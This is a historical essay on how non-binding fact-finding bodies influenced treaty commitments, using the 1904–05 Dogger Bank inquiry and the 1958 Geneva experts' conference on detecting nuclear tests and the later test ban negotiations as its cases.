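# Fact-Finding Bodies Before Treaty Negotiations on Emerging Technologies

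## What a fact-finding body is and how its findings could affect a treaty

A fact-finding body is a group that establishes facts or assesses conduct. Its report is not binding, and it has no power to negotiate. Governments have used such bodies for more than a century. Some investigated a single incident at sea. Others assessed whether instruments could detect a secret weapons test, as experts from East and West did at Geneva in 1958. Evaluators embedded in AI companies do a related job, though companies rather than governments grant them access.

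Diplomats hold a negotiating mandate, which is formal authority from their governments to bargain over the text of an agreement. They produce commitments, which are undertakings to act or refrain from acting, made in a treaty or a looser political statement. Companies can also make commitments, through public pledges. A fact-finding body cannot commit anyone, and it is harder than it looks to establish whether its findings change what others commit to.

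Legal scholars tend to define fact-finding bodies more narrowly. *Challenging Some Baseline Assumptions about the Evolution of International Commissions of Inquiry* (Becker, 2023) counts only temporary bodies that states or an international organisation create to make non-binding findings of fact about a specific incident, dispute or situation. Such bodies may also draw legal conclusions or make recommendations. This definition leaves out standing panels and assessors hired by companies, and both matter for emerging technologies, where there is often no incident yet to investigate. The United Nations' 1991 declaration on fact-finding defines it as any activity meant to obtain the detailed knowledge that UN organs need to keep the peace. That wording usefully links fact-finding to an authority that needs the findings, though such an authority does not always exist.

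### The Dogger Bank inquiry, 1904–05

On the night of 21–22 October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to the war with Japan in the Far East came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull on the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea, and opened fire. The shooting lasted ten to twelve minutes, killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one boat and damaged five more. The Russian commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, reported that torpedo boats had attacked him. Arthur Balfour, the British prime minister, ridiculed this claim, since experts put the nearest Japanese warship 14,000 miles away. He also said in his speech that the government had come close to contemplating war, according to the New Zealand Herald's report, *Mr. Balfour's Criticisms*, in the Papers Past archive.

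France suggested an international inquiry, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* recounts. The procedure was only five years old. After the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour in 1898, Spanish and American boards of inquiry reached different conclusions about the cause, and the two countries went to war. Delegates at The Hague had that episode fresh in mind when they wrote commissions of inquiry into the 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*. They recommended these commissions for disputes over points of fact "involving neither honour nor vital interests".

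Britain and Russia set the terms in the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), which they signed at St Petersburg on 25 November. The body would consist of five senior naval officers: one each from Britain, Russia, France and the United States, and a fifth, who turned out to be Austrian. They were to report on all the circumstances, particularly who was responsible and how much blame fell on the subjects of either country. They would decide by majority, but all five had to sign the report. On access, meaning the people, places and records that a fact-finding body may examine, each government promised to supply whatever was needed "to the utmost extent which they may find possible". Each therefore judged for itself how much to hand over.

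Assigning blame goes beyond establishing facts, and *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016) uses the case to argue that early commissions were never the pure fact-finders they were later believed to be. The article also describes the commission's authority as extending to punishment, but the Declaration's articles go no further than responsibility and blame. The link to punishment came from a separate promise. According to a press account in Papers Past, the Russian ambassador, Count Benckendorff, had authorised Balfour to announce that Russia would try and punish anyone the tribunal found guilty.

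The commissioners reported on 26 February 1905, and the American ambassador in London sent Washington a full translation (Choate, 1905, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*). All five agreed that the trawlers had committed no hostile act. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats among the trawlers or nearby, that opening fire was "not justifiable", and that Rozhdestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner dissented, convinced that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. Shells had hit one of the fleet's own cruisers, the Aurora, and the commissioners said lookouts on the flagship might have mistaken her for an attacker. They did not have enough information to explain why the ships had kept firing to port. They added that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military qualities or his humanity.

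None of this obliged Russia to do anything. Under Article 14 of the convention, a commission's report is limited to a statement of facts, is not an arbitral award, and leaves the parties "entire freedom" over what effect to give it. In arbitration under the same convention, by contrast, the parties agree beforehand to submit to the award (Articles 18 and 31), which ends the dispute without appeal (Article 54). The two procedures are easily confused. The commissioners named no sum and ordered no payment, but the Permanent Court of Arbitration's own overview page, *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry*, credits the commission with having "indemnified the British".

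Russia still paid compensation. A London cable of 10 March in Papers Past reports that Benckendorff gave the British foreign secretary £65,000 for the Hull fishermen. Britain had, on its own initiative, reduced their claims from more than £103,000. Five days later, a minister told the House of Commons that, as far as he was aware, the payment closed the matter, according to Hansard (1905).

Russia had promised the money in October, before the commission existed, so the commission's findings did not prompt that promise. The Spectator (1904) lists "liberal compensation" among the terms that Balfour announced at Southampton, along with a guarantee of precautions against any repetition. In another column, The Spectator observed that, after those undertakings, only the investigation by an impartial tribunal was still at issue.

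### What such bodies are asked, and who sits on them

The Dogger Bank commissioners assessed conduct, examining what the fleet had done and whether it was justified. Such work often includes attribution, which is a finding on who carried out an act, as distinct from whether the act took place. Nobody doubted whose guns had hit the trawlers at Dogger Bank, but the attacker's identity mattered a great deal in the case of the Dutch steamer Tubantia, which sank after an explosion in March 1916. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Loss of the Dutch Steamer Tubantia*, the evidence included torpedo fragments in the ship's launches that came from German naval armament. Assessing conduct requires more intrusive access than any other kind of fact-finding, and that access must come from the party with the most to lose.

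A fact-finding body can describe a hazard without accusing anyone. Experts might ask how fast a chemical destroys ozone, or what a new class of weapon could do to a city's water supply, and they can usually answer much of the question from published research and measurements of the natural world. Getting data is a problem mainly when the hazard comes from something that a few companies or armed forces make, because the makers hold the data.

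A fact-finding body can also test whether a rule could be verified, meaning whether one party could check that another is keeping a commitment or making a true claim. Experts can estimate how often the other parties would notice if one secretly continued a banned activity, and how many false alarms they would have to investigate. Experts can do this without an actual breach to study, but their estimate depends on how hard they assume the violator would try to avoid detection, and it may require data that governments prefer not to share.

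These jobs are worth separating because a body that does one well may not do the others well. For example, it could explain convincingly why a weapon is dangerous without showing that inspectors could find it.

A body's composition also matters, and its title is a poor guide to it. Becker points out that readers can usually tell little about how a body works from names such as "commission", "mission" and "panel". Rival states may each name scientists, who then try to agree on a joint text. If they succeed, neither government can easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. The Dogger Bank commission was similar, except that members from outside the dispute held three of the five seats and could outvote either side.

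A group of government experts is broader, with many states sending officials or advisers. These groups commonly work by consensus, so any participant can block a decision or a report. If a text is adopted, every participating government has acquiesced to it, but it may contain little that any of them objected to.

Independent scientists who serve in a personal capacity can write more bluntly, but governments have not committed themselves to the findings and can ignore them. Finally, the party under examination may hire or invite outside assessors. They may get closer to the evidence than any international panel could, but they depend on that party for access, often for their fee, and sometimes for permission to publish.

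### From a finding to a commitment

A report that binds no one can still change what states agree to, for example by reducing uncertainty that all the parties share. Two governments may both suspect that a practice is dangerous, but neither may be willing to give it up on a suspicion. If a credible body shows that the danger is real and affects both, each has a new reason to act. Clearer facts can also weaken support for an agreement. Suppose two countries support a limit on a factory's emissions because neither knows where the wind will carry them. A careful study then finds that all the emissions land in one of the two, and the other stops supporting the limit.

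A finding can also reveal something that only one side knew. In October 1904 the Russians knew what orders their ships had received, and the British knew whether they had sheltered Japanese torpedo boats. Assurances from either government would have been weak evidence, because a government with something to hide would have given the same assurances as one with nothing to hide. Outsiders who hear witnesses from both sides can make an honest account more believable than a false one, but how much more depends on their access to evidence. When the parties decide for themselves what to supply, as they did here, gaps in the evidence are hard to interpret. The missing explanation for the firing to port might mean that Russia withheld something, or that nobody on those ships knew the reason.

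The remaining route matters most for arms control. A state may be willing to give up a weapon if its rivals do, and still refuse to sign because it fears that they would cheat. A body that shows cheating would be seen removes that particular objection. A little algebra shows what such a finding can do and where it stops. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating undetected, *C* what it loses if the others catch it and respond, and *p* the chance that they catch it. Cheating pays, on average, when

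(1 − *p*)*G* > *pC*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *C*).

If the response would harm the cheat as much as cheating would benefit it, an even chance of detection is enough to remove the expected advantage. If the response would do only a tenth as much harm, the chance of detection has to reach about 91 per cent. If nobody would respond, only certain detection deters. Technical experts can estimate *p* and suggest ways to raise it, but they have no say over *C*, which depends on what governments are prepared to do to one another. If the experts report that *p* is low, negotiators may drop the rule or limit it to what can be monitored.

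None of these routes removes a conflict of interests. Two states can agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether to have it, because one of them expects to win with it. The Hague delegates seem to have understood this, since they confined inquiry to disputes that touched neither honour nor vital interests. The Dogger Bank affair did touch honour. Balfour said so, and took the admiral's story as a slur on Britain's conduct as a neutral. The two governments could still send it to an inquiry because they had already dealt with most of what divided them. Russia had "admitted the principle", in Balfour's words as reported by The Spectator, and only the details were left to find out.

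### Whether to withhold the power to bargain

Governments usually don't let their fact-finders negotiate, and there are decent reasons for this. Experts who cannot make concessions have less reason to skew an estimate to protect a bargaining position. Taking part also carries little political risk, because a government that sends a scientist or lets an inspector in has not accepted any limit on itself. And because the outcome isn't settled in advance, a government that is undecided about a treaty, or opposed to it, can join without endorsing one.

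Becker summarises two arguments made by Friedrich Martens, the Russian jurist who did most to promote commissions of inquiry in 1899. An impartial account of the facts would help the parties settle by negotiation or arbitration, and the time needed to produce it would let tempers cool before misinformation or public hysteria led a country into war. The Dogger Bank case supports the second argument better than the first. The Spectator (1905) wrote that without the foreign secretary's good sense Britain might have gone to war over whether a Russian admiral had acted in good faith, an error that had seemed natural to many Englishmen only months earlier. This is one weekly's opinion, but it fits what Balfour had said in October.

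The argument about candour looks weaker. On the central question of whether there had been torpedo boats, the Russian officer sided with his own government. He had no power to bargain, but evidently still felt loyal to it. Withholding a mandate to negotiate protects candour only if the members are also free of instructions and of career worries that would influence them in the same way.

The first argument against the separation is that it causes delay. Three months passed between the Declaration and the report, which helped when the alternative was war. But when a technology changes from month to month, a report may be out of date by the time negotiators can use it. Nor does anyone have to act on the report. *International commissions of inquiry*, a framework article on the effects of such bodies, lists both inspiring further action and substituting for it as possible effects of an inquiry.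 A government that wants to appear active without acting may therefore favor an inquiry.

A subtler objection is that bargaining happens anyway, under the name of fact-finding. Becker concedes that some supposed fact-finding may really be high-level diplomacy. The Gisborne Times' *North Sea Commission* (1905), for example, relayed the view that the commission's report was "diplomatically designed" to end the matter quietly. The Spectator disagreed, arguing that the report's softer passages matched the facts, since the admiral had honestly believed that his ships were in danger.

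The text of the report allows either reading. Most of the criticism of Rozhdestvensky came from "the majority", while all five commissioners agreed that he had done everything he could to keep his ships from firing on boats they recognised as trawlers, and that he had enough reason to sail on afterwards. Five officers might well have divided that way if they were judging honestly, or if they knew that the Russian among them had to sign. Anyone who reads a report agreed by rivals has this problem, and readers usually deal with it by checking whether the members recorded dissent, and whether they changed the wording after seeing new evidence or after hearing from their capitals.

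States have rarely used the Hague procedure. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports, the last from March 1962, on an incident between Britain and Denmark. Becker warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a short list, because the League of Nations and the United Nations set up many inquiries of their own that are not on it.

### Four questions about influence

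A treaty can follow a report without being influenced by it. Four questions help test whether a finding influenced a treaty commitment: did the commitment come after the finding, does its text use the finding, did the negotiators cite the finding, and would the parties have made the commitment anyway?

The order of events is the easiest evidence of influence to check, but also the weakest. It can rule influence out if a commitment was made before the report appeared, even if it was carried out afterwards. A treaty's use of material from a report is better evidence. If a treaty adopts a threshold, definition or monitoring method that had already appeared in an expert report, coincidence is unlikely, although the experts and the negotiators may both have taken it from an earlier source.

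Negotiators cite reports that changed their minds, but they also cite reports that support decisions they have already made, so a citation alone doesn't show that a report had influence. *International commissions of inquiry* lists justification both before and after a decision among an inquiry's possible effects. A private record from the middle of a negotiation is therefore better evidence of influence than a speech at the signing ceremony.

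The most important question is whether the parties would have made the commitment without the finding, and it can't be settled directly from any document. Relevant evidence includes promises that predate the finding, states that made the same commitment without it, and other events that would have been enough on their own, such as a change of leader or a cheap substitute for the banned product. The effect will often be partial, since a finding may change a treaty's scope or timing without changing whether the parties sign.

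Dogger Bank gives unusually clear answers because the dates of Russia's undertakings are well documented. Russia paid the £65,000 after the report, but it had promised compensation four months earlier, and the figure came from Britain's revision of the fishermen's claims. Russia had also promised precautions in October, and Hansard records that by 22 February, four days before the commissioners reported, Balfour could assure Parliament that the whole Russian fleet had special instructions. By this test, neither undertaking was an effect of the finding. The agreement to hold an inquiry, reached in the autumn of 1904 before there were any findings, gave two angry governments an alternative to fighting.

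Only the promise to try the guilty depended on the commissioners' findings. They held the admiral responsible but added that this did not discredit him. By mid-March, Britain was not negotiating with Russia on the subject.

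## The 1958 Geneva experts and the nuclear test ban

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect a secret nuclear test, so that governments would know whether they could check a ban on testing. Unlike the Dogger Bank commissioners, they were not investigating something that had already happened. No test ban existed, and the two sides had not yet agreed to negotiate one.

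### Why the experts met before the diplomats

Fallout, the radioactive debris from explosions in the open air, made nuclear testing a public issue. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Washington and Moscow both came to see a need for talks but disagreed about what should come first, as Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (CTBT stands for comprehensive test ban treaty). The Soviet Union wanted everyone to stop testing first and arrange monitoring later, arguing that inspections without a treaty would help American spies. The United States wanted monitoring first because it thought a closed society could test in secret more easily than an open one. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviets unexpectedly accepted control posts on their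 territory. They also accepted a British suggestion that technical groups study how to monitor a ban.

The Americans began with their own study. Early in 1958 James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe. It reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT.) The panel included no seismologist, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on interviews with many of the participants. Edward Teller, the physicist who argued most forcefully for further testing, complained that the panel had ignored the possibility of cheating.

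On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but he needed a better answer, and in a letter on 8 April he repeated an earlier proposal for a meeting of technical experts. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, apparently drafted the letter himself and thought the Soviets were very unlikely to accept. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, arguing that a ban was a political matter. Eisenhower wrote again on 28 April, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The State Department sent this letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme.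 Khrushchev accepted on 9 May.

The Soviets took Eisenhower's sentence to mean that the conference was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant that it would show whether a treaty was feasible. The conference opened on 1 July with two days of argument over whether success would oblige everyone to stop testing. The Soviets then asked for a day's delay and gave way, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* by Scoville, an adviser to the Western delegation.

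### The delegations and their instructions

The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent one joint delegation, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania made up the other side. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western group. The administration chose American scientists with moderate views in the domestic debate and left Teller out. The State Department sent only three junior advisers. Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, which also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but Jacobson and Stein report that the participants could see he was crucial in setting the Eastern position.

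Dulles told the American experts that their mission was "purely technical". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that officials in Washington would decide whether a given system was good enough, and that it need not be perfect as long as the Soviet Union would find the risk of being caught unacceptable. This was sensible, but any network misses explosions below some size, and the experts needed to know how large an undetected test the country could tolerate. Nobody in Washington had decided that. Jacobson and Stein say that the administration left the question to the delegation in Geneva. The British government gave its scientists equally few instructions, but urged them to help bring about an agreement.

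The Western scientists referred a disputed text to Washington only once, over aircraft flights. The Soviets seem to have kept in closer touch with Moscow, and they delayed for several weeks on the same question. The experts could not commit anyone to a ban, but they bargained, and Jacobson and Stein call their work a negotiating task.

Both sides kept secret how well their detection systems performed, along with any tests that the other might have missed. Fedorov made one exception late in the conference, when he announced that Soviet instruments had detected 32 explosions in the current American series in the Pacific. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced only 14. The Americans had planned and attempted 32, but only 30 had gone off, so the Western scientists concluded that the Soviet number had not come from detecting explosions. Soviet ships may have been listening to American communications.

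### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

The experts agreed on four means of detection. Acoustic instruments could pick up the pressure wave from a one-kiloton explosion in the air, and the sound of even small explosions carried 10,000 kilometres underwater. An explosion on or above the ground also gives off a radio pulse, though at more than 1,000 kilometres it is hard to distinguish from lightning. Radioactive debris was the best proof. Ground posts could collect it within 5 to 20 days, and aircraft could do so in 2 to 5 days and locate the explosion more accurately. The Soviets resisted the use of aircraft, evidently because they feared spying, but eventually accepted flights by the host country's own planes, on set routes, with foreign observers aboard. The experts had almost no data on explosions at very high altitude and recommended no method for detecting them.

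Underground tests were much harder to identify. If no debris escapes, the only evidence at a distance is shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause. To tell the two apart, seismologists in 1958 relied on the first wave to arrive, called the P-wave, which travels through rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so at some stations the ground should first move down.

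A single clear downward movement therefore rules out an explosion. Upward movement at every station doesn't prove one, since the stations may all lie where an earthquake pushed the ground upwards. The experts therefore wanted a strong signal at five or more stations. If an earthquake had an even chance of moving the ground upwards at any one station, it would look like an explosion half the time with one station, but only about 3 per cent of the time with five independent stations. Real stations aren't independent, and background noise often hides the first movement, so the experts claimed less than this. Even with perfect records, the method could only show that an event was not an explosion.

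The experts also had very little experience to go on. The only contained underground nuclear test by then was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission first said that stations had detected it no more than 400 kilometres (250 miles) away, then raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested that a station in Alaska had recorded it. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record has many other signals of similar size from the same day. The Americans were wary of extrapolating from Rainier, while the Soviets preferred to reason from theory and from TNT explosions. Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate on the Soviet side, amused the Western scientists by saying that the experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories.

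### The network and the events it could not identify

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect the sound of explosions in the air, and wanted existing earthquake stations to monitor underground tests. The Western scientists objected that the host country could fake the evidence, since switching a few wires at most stations would make an upward movement look like a downward one. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, with the first movement visible at five stations. Fedorov said this number was unacceptable.

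William Penney, who led the British scientists, offered a compromise that both sides accepted with small changes. The network would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 ships. Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, 1,700 in quieter parts of the continents and 2,000 to 3,500 in quiet ocean areas. Each land post would have about ten seismometers and 30 specialists, and the Soviet Union would host 15 to 20 posts. The system would work well for underground events of five kilotons or more but would identify only a small share of those near one kiloton. The five-kiloton figure came from bargaining over the size of the network, since the Soviets had first wanted reliable detection down to one kiloton with far fewer posts.

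At five kilotons, the experts expected to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as earthquakes. The Soviets put the remainder at 20 a year and the Americans at 100, which implies between 200 and 1,000 earthquakes of that size worldwide each year. If a government secretly exploded one five-kiloton device underground, no station would record a downward first movement, so nobody could dismiss the event as an earthquake. Nor could anyone distinguish it from the 20 to 100 earthquakes that the network failed to identify that year. An outsider who picked one of these events at random and called it a test would be wrong at least 95 per cent of the time.

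Inspectors therefore have to visit the sites of unidentified events. If there are 100 such events and inspectors choose 20 at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of visiting the site of a given secret test. With three inspections, the chance is 3 per cent. An even chance of detection would be enough to deter a state with as much to lose as to gain from cheating. Even if every visit to a real test site produced proof, reaching that level would take 50 inspections a year on the American estimate and 10 on the Soviet one.

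An inspection probably wouldn't find proof of a secret underground test. The monitoring network could place an event only within a radius of about five miles, so inspectors would have to search nearly 80 square miles for tunnels, mine shafts and signs of recent work. Proof might require drilling hundreds of feet for radioactive rock. After the Rainier test, investigators took more than two months to find any, even though they knew exactly where the bomb had exploded.

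The experts finished on 21 August and agreed that a control system was technically feasible. According to Scoville's summary, they thought it would probably detect and identify any explosion down to one kiloton, except those underground. It could deter secret underground tests if inspectors visited every unidentified event above five kilotons and a random selection of smaller ones. Without inspections, it could not positively identify even a large underground test.

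Soviet behaviour at the conference surprised many of the Americans, who had suspected that Moscow wanted a ban it could secretly break. Scoville argues that a government with such a plan would have welcomed a less sensitive network. He predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught in a hidden test, as it did in 1961. The experts did not settle when inspections should take place. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

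### New data and the cavity theory

On 22 August Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report". He also promised to stop testing for a year from the start of talks, unless the Soviets resumed. Khrushchev complained that a year was just the time needed to prepare the next series of tests, but accepted the date for the talks. All three nuclear powers then tested intensively for two months, and the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. After three weeks the diplomats still had not agreed on an agenda. The Soviets tabled a draft treaty that would have used the experts' network to check compliance. The West rejected it, partly because it created no organisation to run the network.

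Meanwhile the Americans had been analysing Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada in October 1958. It included eight underground explosions, but only two gave useful seismic data: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19. On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American delegate, told Tsarapkin that the experts had been too optimistic. The network would reach 90 per cent identification at about 20 kilotons, not five. Earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion were perhaps 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had assumed.

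The seven best stations near Rainier had apparently given unusually strong readings, so American seismologists lowered their estimate of the test's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also concluded that the first movement had to be three times as large as the background noise, not twice, before anyone could read its direction. The lower magnitude mattered because if an explosion of a given size shakes the ground less than expected, it has to be distinguished from many more earthquakes. On the figures the United States was then using, the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.

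Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, up from an earlier estimate of 20 to 100. This increase of at least thirtyfold followed two more usable explosions. The evidence was weaker than the size of the revision suggests, because the change in Rainier's magnitude was less than half its stated margin of error of ±0.4.

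A second setback came from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the Air Force. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms it, sending out strong waves. Latter calculated that in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls would be too low to cause this damage, so the rock would spring back and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times smaller. At the 1958 conference Bethe had presented a paper arguing that nobody could muffle an explosion this way. A year later he helped Latter present the theory to the Soviets.

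In March 1959 a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner gave a more hopeful assessment. It thought a cavity could probably reduce an explosion's apparent size about tenfold, so that a 20-kiloton explosion might look like a two-kiloton one. It also suggested ten times as many seismometers at each post, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. The panel's research proposals led to Project Vela, a large American programme that transformed seismology. But the panel's improved network would have put far more equipment on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government had already found the earlier network hard to accept.

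### The working groups of 1959

In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused. The Soviets agreed to a first technical working group that summer, on tests at high altitude and in space, but they resisted reopening the seismic findings. On 19 May Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told his American and British counterparts that the number of inspections was a political matter unrelated to the number of suspicious events. *Telegram From Secretary of State Herter to the Department of State* reported that Gromyko also opposed any attempt to disavow the previous summer's findings.

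Gromyko was partly right. Seismologists cannot calculate the right number of inspections until governments decide how much risk of cheating is acceptable. But the protection that a fixed number of inspections provides depends on how many suspicious events they have to cover. Three inspections protect much better against cheating when there are ten such events than when there are a hundred.

The second technical working group met late in 1959 to examine the Hardtack data. The Soviet scientists objected, weakly, that the seismometers were not the models specified in 1958. They pointed out, more convincingly, that fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. They also noted that the American average included readings from what seismologists call the shadow zone, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where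 a layer deep in the earth scatters and weakens the waves. Leaving those readings out would have raised the magnitudes, lowered the number of comparable earthquakes and weakened the case for inspections.

Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory, and the Soviets eventually conceded that it was theoretically sound but said nobody had shown it could work in practice. British experiments with small TNT charges in cavities seemed to support the theory. The group also could not agree on what should trigger an inspection. It issued a record of its proceedings with four annexes. One contained agreed recommendations for better equipment, and the other three gave the Soviet, British and American views.

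In 1958, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of past tests to show that Soviet estimates for acoustic detection were too generous, and the Soviets accepted a Western draft with only minor changes. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, observes that Soviet and American scientists later disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. Concessions like those of 1958 became rare, probably because by late 1959 everyone could see how many inspections a change in the figures would justify.

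### Inspections and the treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would exclude underground tests below magnitude 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit perhaps 30 per cent of unidentified events, or about 20 a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 such events a year. A single hidden test would then have a 30 per cent chance of being inspected, and a series of five would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one inspection. The Soviets accepted the threshold on condition that everyone also stopped smaller tests for the time being, and later offered three inspections. With three inspections among 67 events, a series of five tests would escape inspection about four times out of five.

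The estimates kept moving while the diplomats argued. The table gives the main ones, as Richards and Zavales report them.

| Date of estimate | Events counted | Unidentified events a year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 5 kilotons and above, worldwide | 20 to 100 |
| Early 1959 | Equivalent to 5 kilotons, worldwide | 700 to 3,000 |
| Early 1959 | Equivalent to 5 kilotons, Soviet Union and China | 100 to 500 |
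| August 1962 | Magnitude 4.75 and above, Soviet Union | 10 to 15 |
| Early 1970s | Equivalent to 5 kilotons, Soviet Union and China | About zero |

On the 1962 figures, three inspections would have covered 20 to 30 per cent of the larger unidentified events, close to the share that Washington had proposed two years earlier. But the United States had by then dropped the threshold and wanted a ban on all underground tests, so many smaller events mattered too. Gnome, an explosion of a few kilotons that the United States set off in New Mexican salt in December 1961, had also shown how badly an inspection could go wrong. Stations in Japan and Sweden detected it, which was encouraging. But seismologists working from the signals alone put its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was really about 350 metres, and would have classed it as an earthquake. They also placed it far enough from the true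 site that inspectors would have searched the wrong area.

The testing moratorium had already collapsed. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after what had obviously been long preparation, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Geneva conference ended in January 1962 without agreement, and negotiations moved to a committee of eighteen nations. In August the West offered the committee two drafts, a comprehensive treaty with inspections and a partial treaty that left out underground tests and created no control system. The Soviets rejected both.

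The Cuban missile crisis that October made both leaders more willing to compromise, but not enough to agree on inspections. President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Richards and Zavales judge that even with a number the Soviets would accept, a comprehensive treaty lacked support in Congress.

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also demand a halt to underground testing. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried once more for a comprehensive ban and tried to arrange for the one seismologist in their delegation to meet Soviet colleagues, but were told that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days the negotiators turned to the 1962 draft of a partial ban. They initialled the treaty on 25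 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty also forbids any other test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It set up no control posts, inspectors or monitoring organisation, so each government had to monitor the others with its own instruments. The dispute over inspections explains much of this arrangement, because atmospheric tests were the easiest to detect from outside a country. But the treaty also bans tests in space, even though the 1958 experts had recommended no method for detecting them and an American panel in 1962 still thought them hard to detect. The negotiators seem to have banned what they could without sending anyone onto another country's soil, even where detection was uncertain.

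### Did the experts help or hinder?

Evidence beyond the order of events suggests that the experts opened the way to negotiation. Eisenhower made his offer one day after they finished and cited their report as its basis, and the first Soviet draft used their network. Before the conference, the Western governments had treated a test ban as one part of a wider disarmament package. Afterwards, a separate negotiation on testing began, although Eisenhower still tied any long suspension to progress on other weapons.

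However, public opinion was also pushing governments toward a moratorium and talks. The State Department defended the moratorium mainly by citing public opinion, and Jacobson and Stein think that once the Soviets had agreed to a conference, any result the experts agreed on would have made negotiations inevitable. The experts therefore had to agree, but the particular figures in their report probably mattered less to the opening of talks. The moratorium was also a political promise that each government could withdraw, as the Soviet Union eventually did.

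Teller and other critics believed that the Soviets had used the conference to manoeuvre Washington into a ban based on a system whose weaknesses the report had played down. The events of 1959 gave this view some support. Both sides had endorsed the experts' figures, so the Soviets could treat any correction as bad faith, and they did so for most of the year. The report also narrowed later research. Jacobson and Stein say that the scientists in Project Vela looked mainly for improvements that would fit the 1958 system, because people generally assumed that the Soviet Union would never grant more access than that system required. Some of the scientists considered this a serious handicap.

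The report did not bind either side for long. Each relied on it when it suited them, and by 1962 they had reversed their positions on it. Western diplomats cited the experts to show that a ban needed international control, and the Soviets replied that science had advanced and national instruments would be enough.

According to Richards and Zavales, the revised estimates that people believed in 1959 were further from the truth than the original figures. Romney had estimated that about 20,000 earthquakes above magnitude 4 occurred worldwide each year, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also assumed that the same formula linked the size of an explosion to its magnitude everywhere. Later evidence showed that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carried seismic waves better. The threshold that the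 United States proposed in 1960 would therefore have limited Soviet tests much more tightly than American ones.

First movements proved very unreliable, as the pessimists had expected, but seismologists found a better method. Relative to the waves they send through the earth's interior, explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do. The surface waves from one American explosion in the Aleutian Islands measured magnitude 3.9, while those from an earthquake with equally strong interior waves would have measured about 6.1. Seismologists could already rule out about 90 per cent of events above magnitude 4.5 because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests, and they used the new comparison to identify the rest. Cavities also proved difficult to build. The Americans planned one for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, and by 1965 they had spent more than its estimated cost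 of $3.2 million without starting construction.

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, and that the 1958 network, which was never built, would have worked down to about magnitude 3, although its stated goal was only magnitude 4. Richards is not a neutral judge, because he is a seismologist whose own institution did much of the early work on surface waves. But the comparison draws on networks that governments later built, including the one for the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty.

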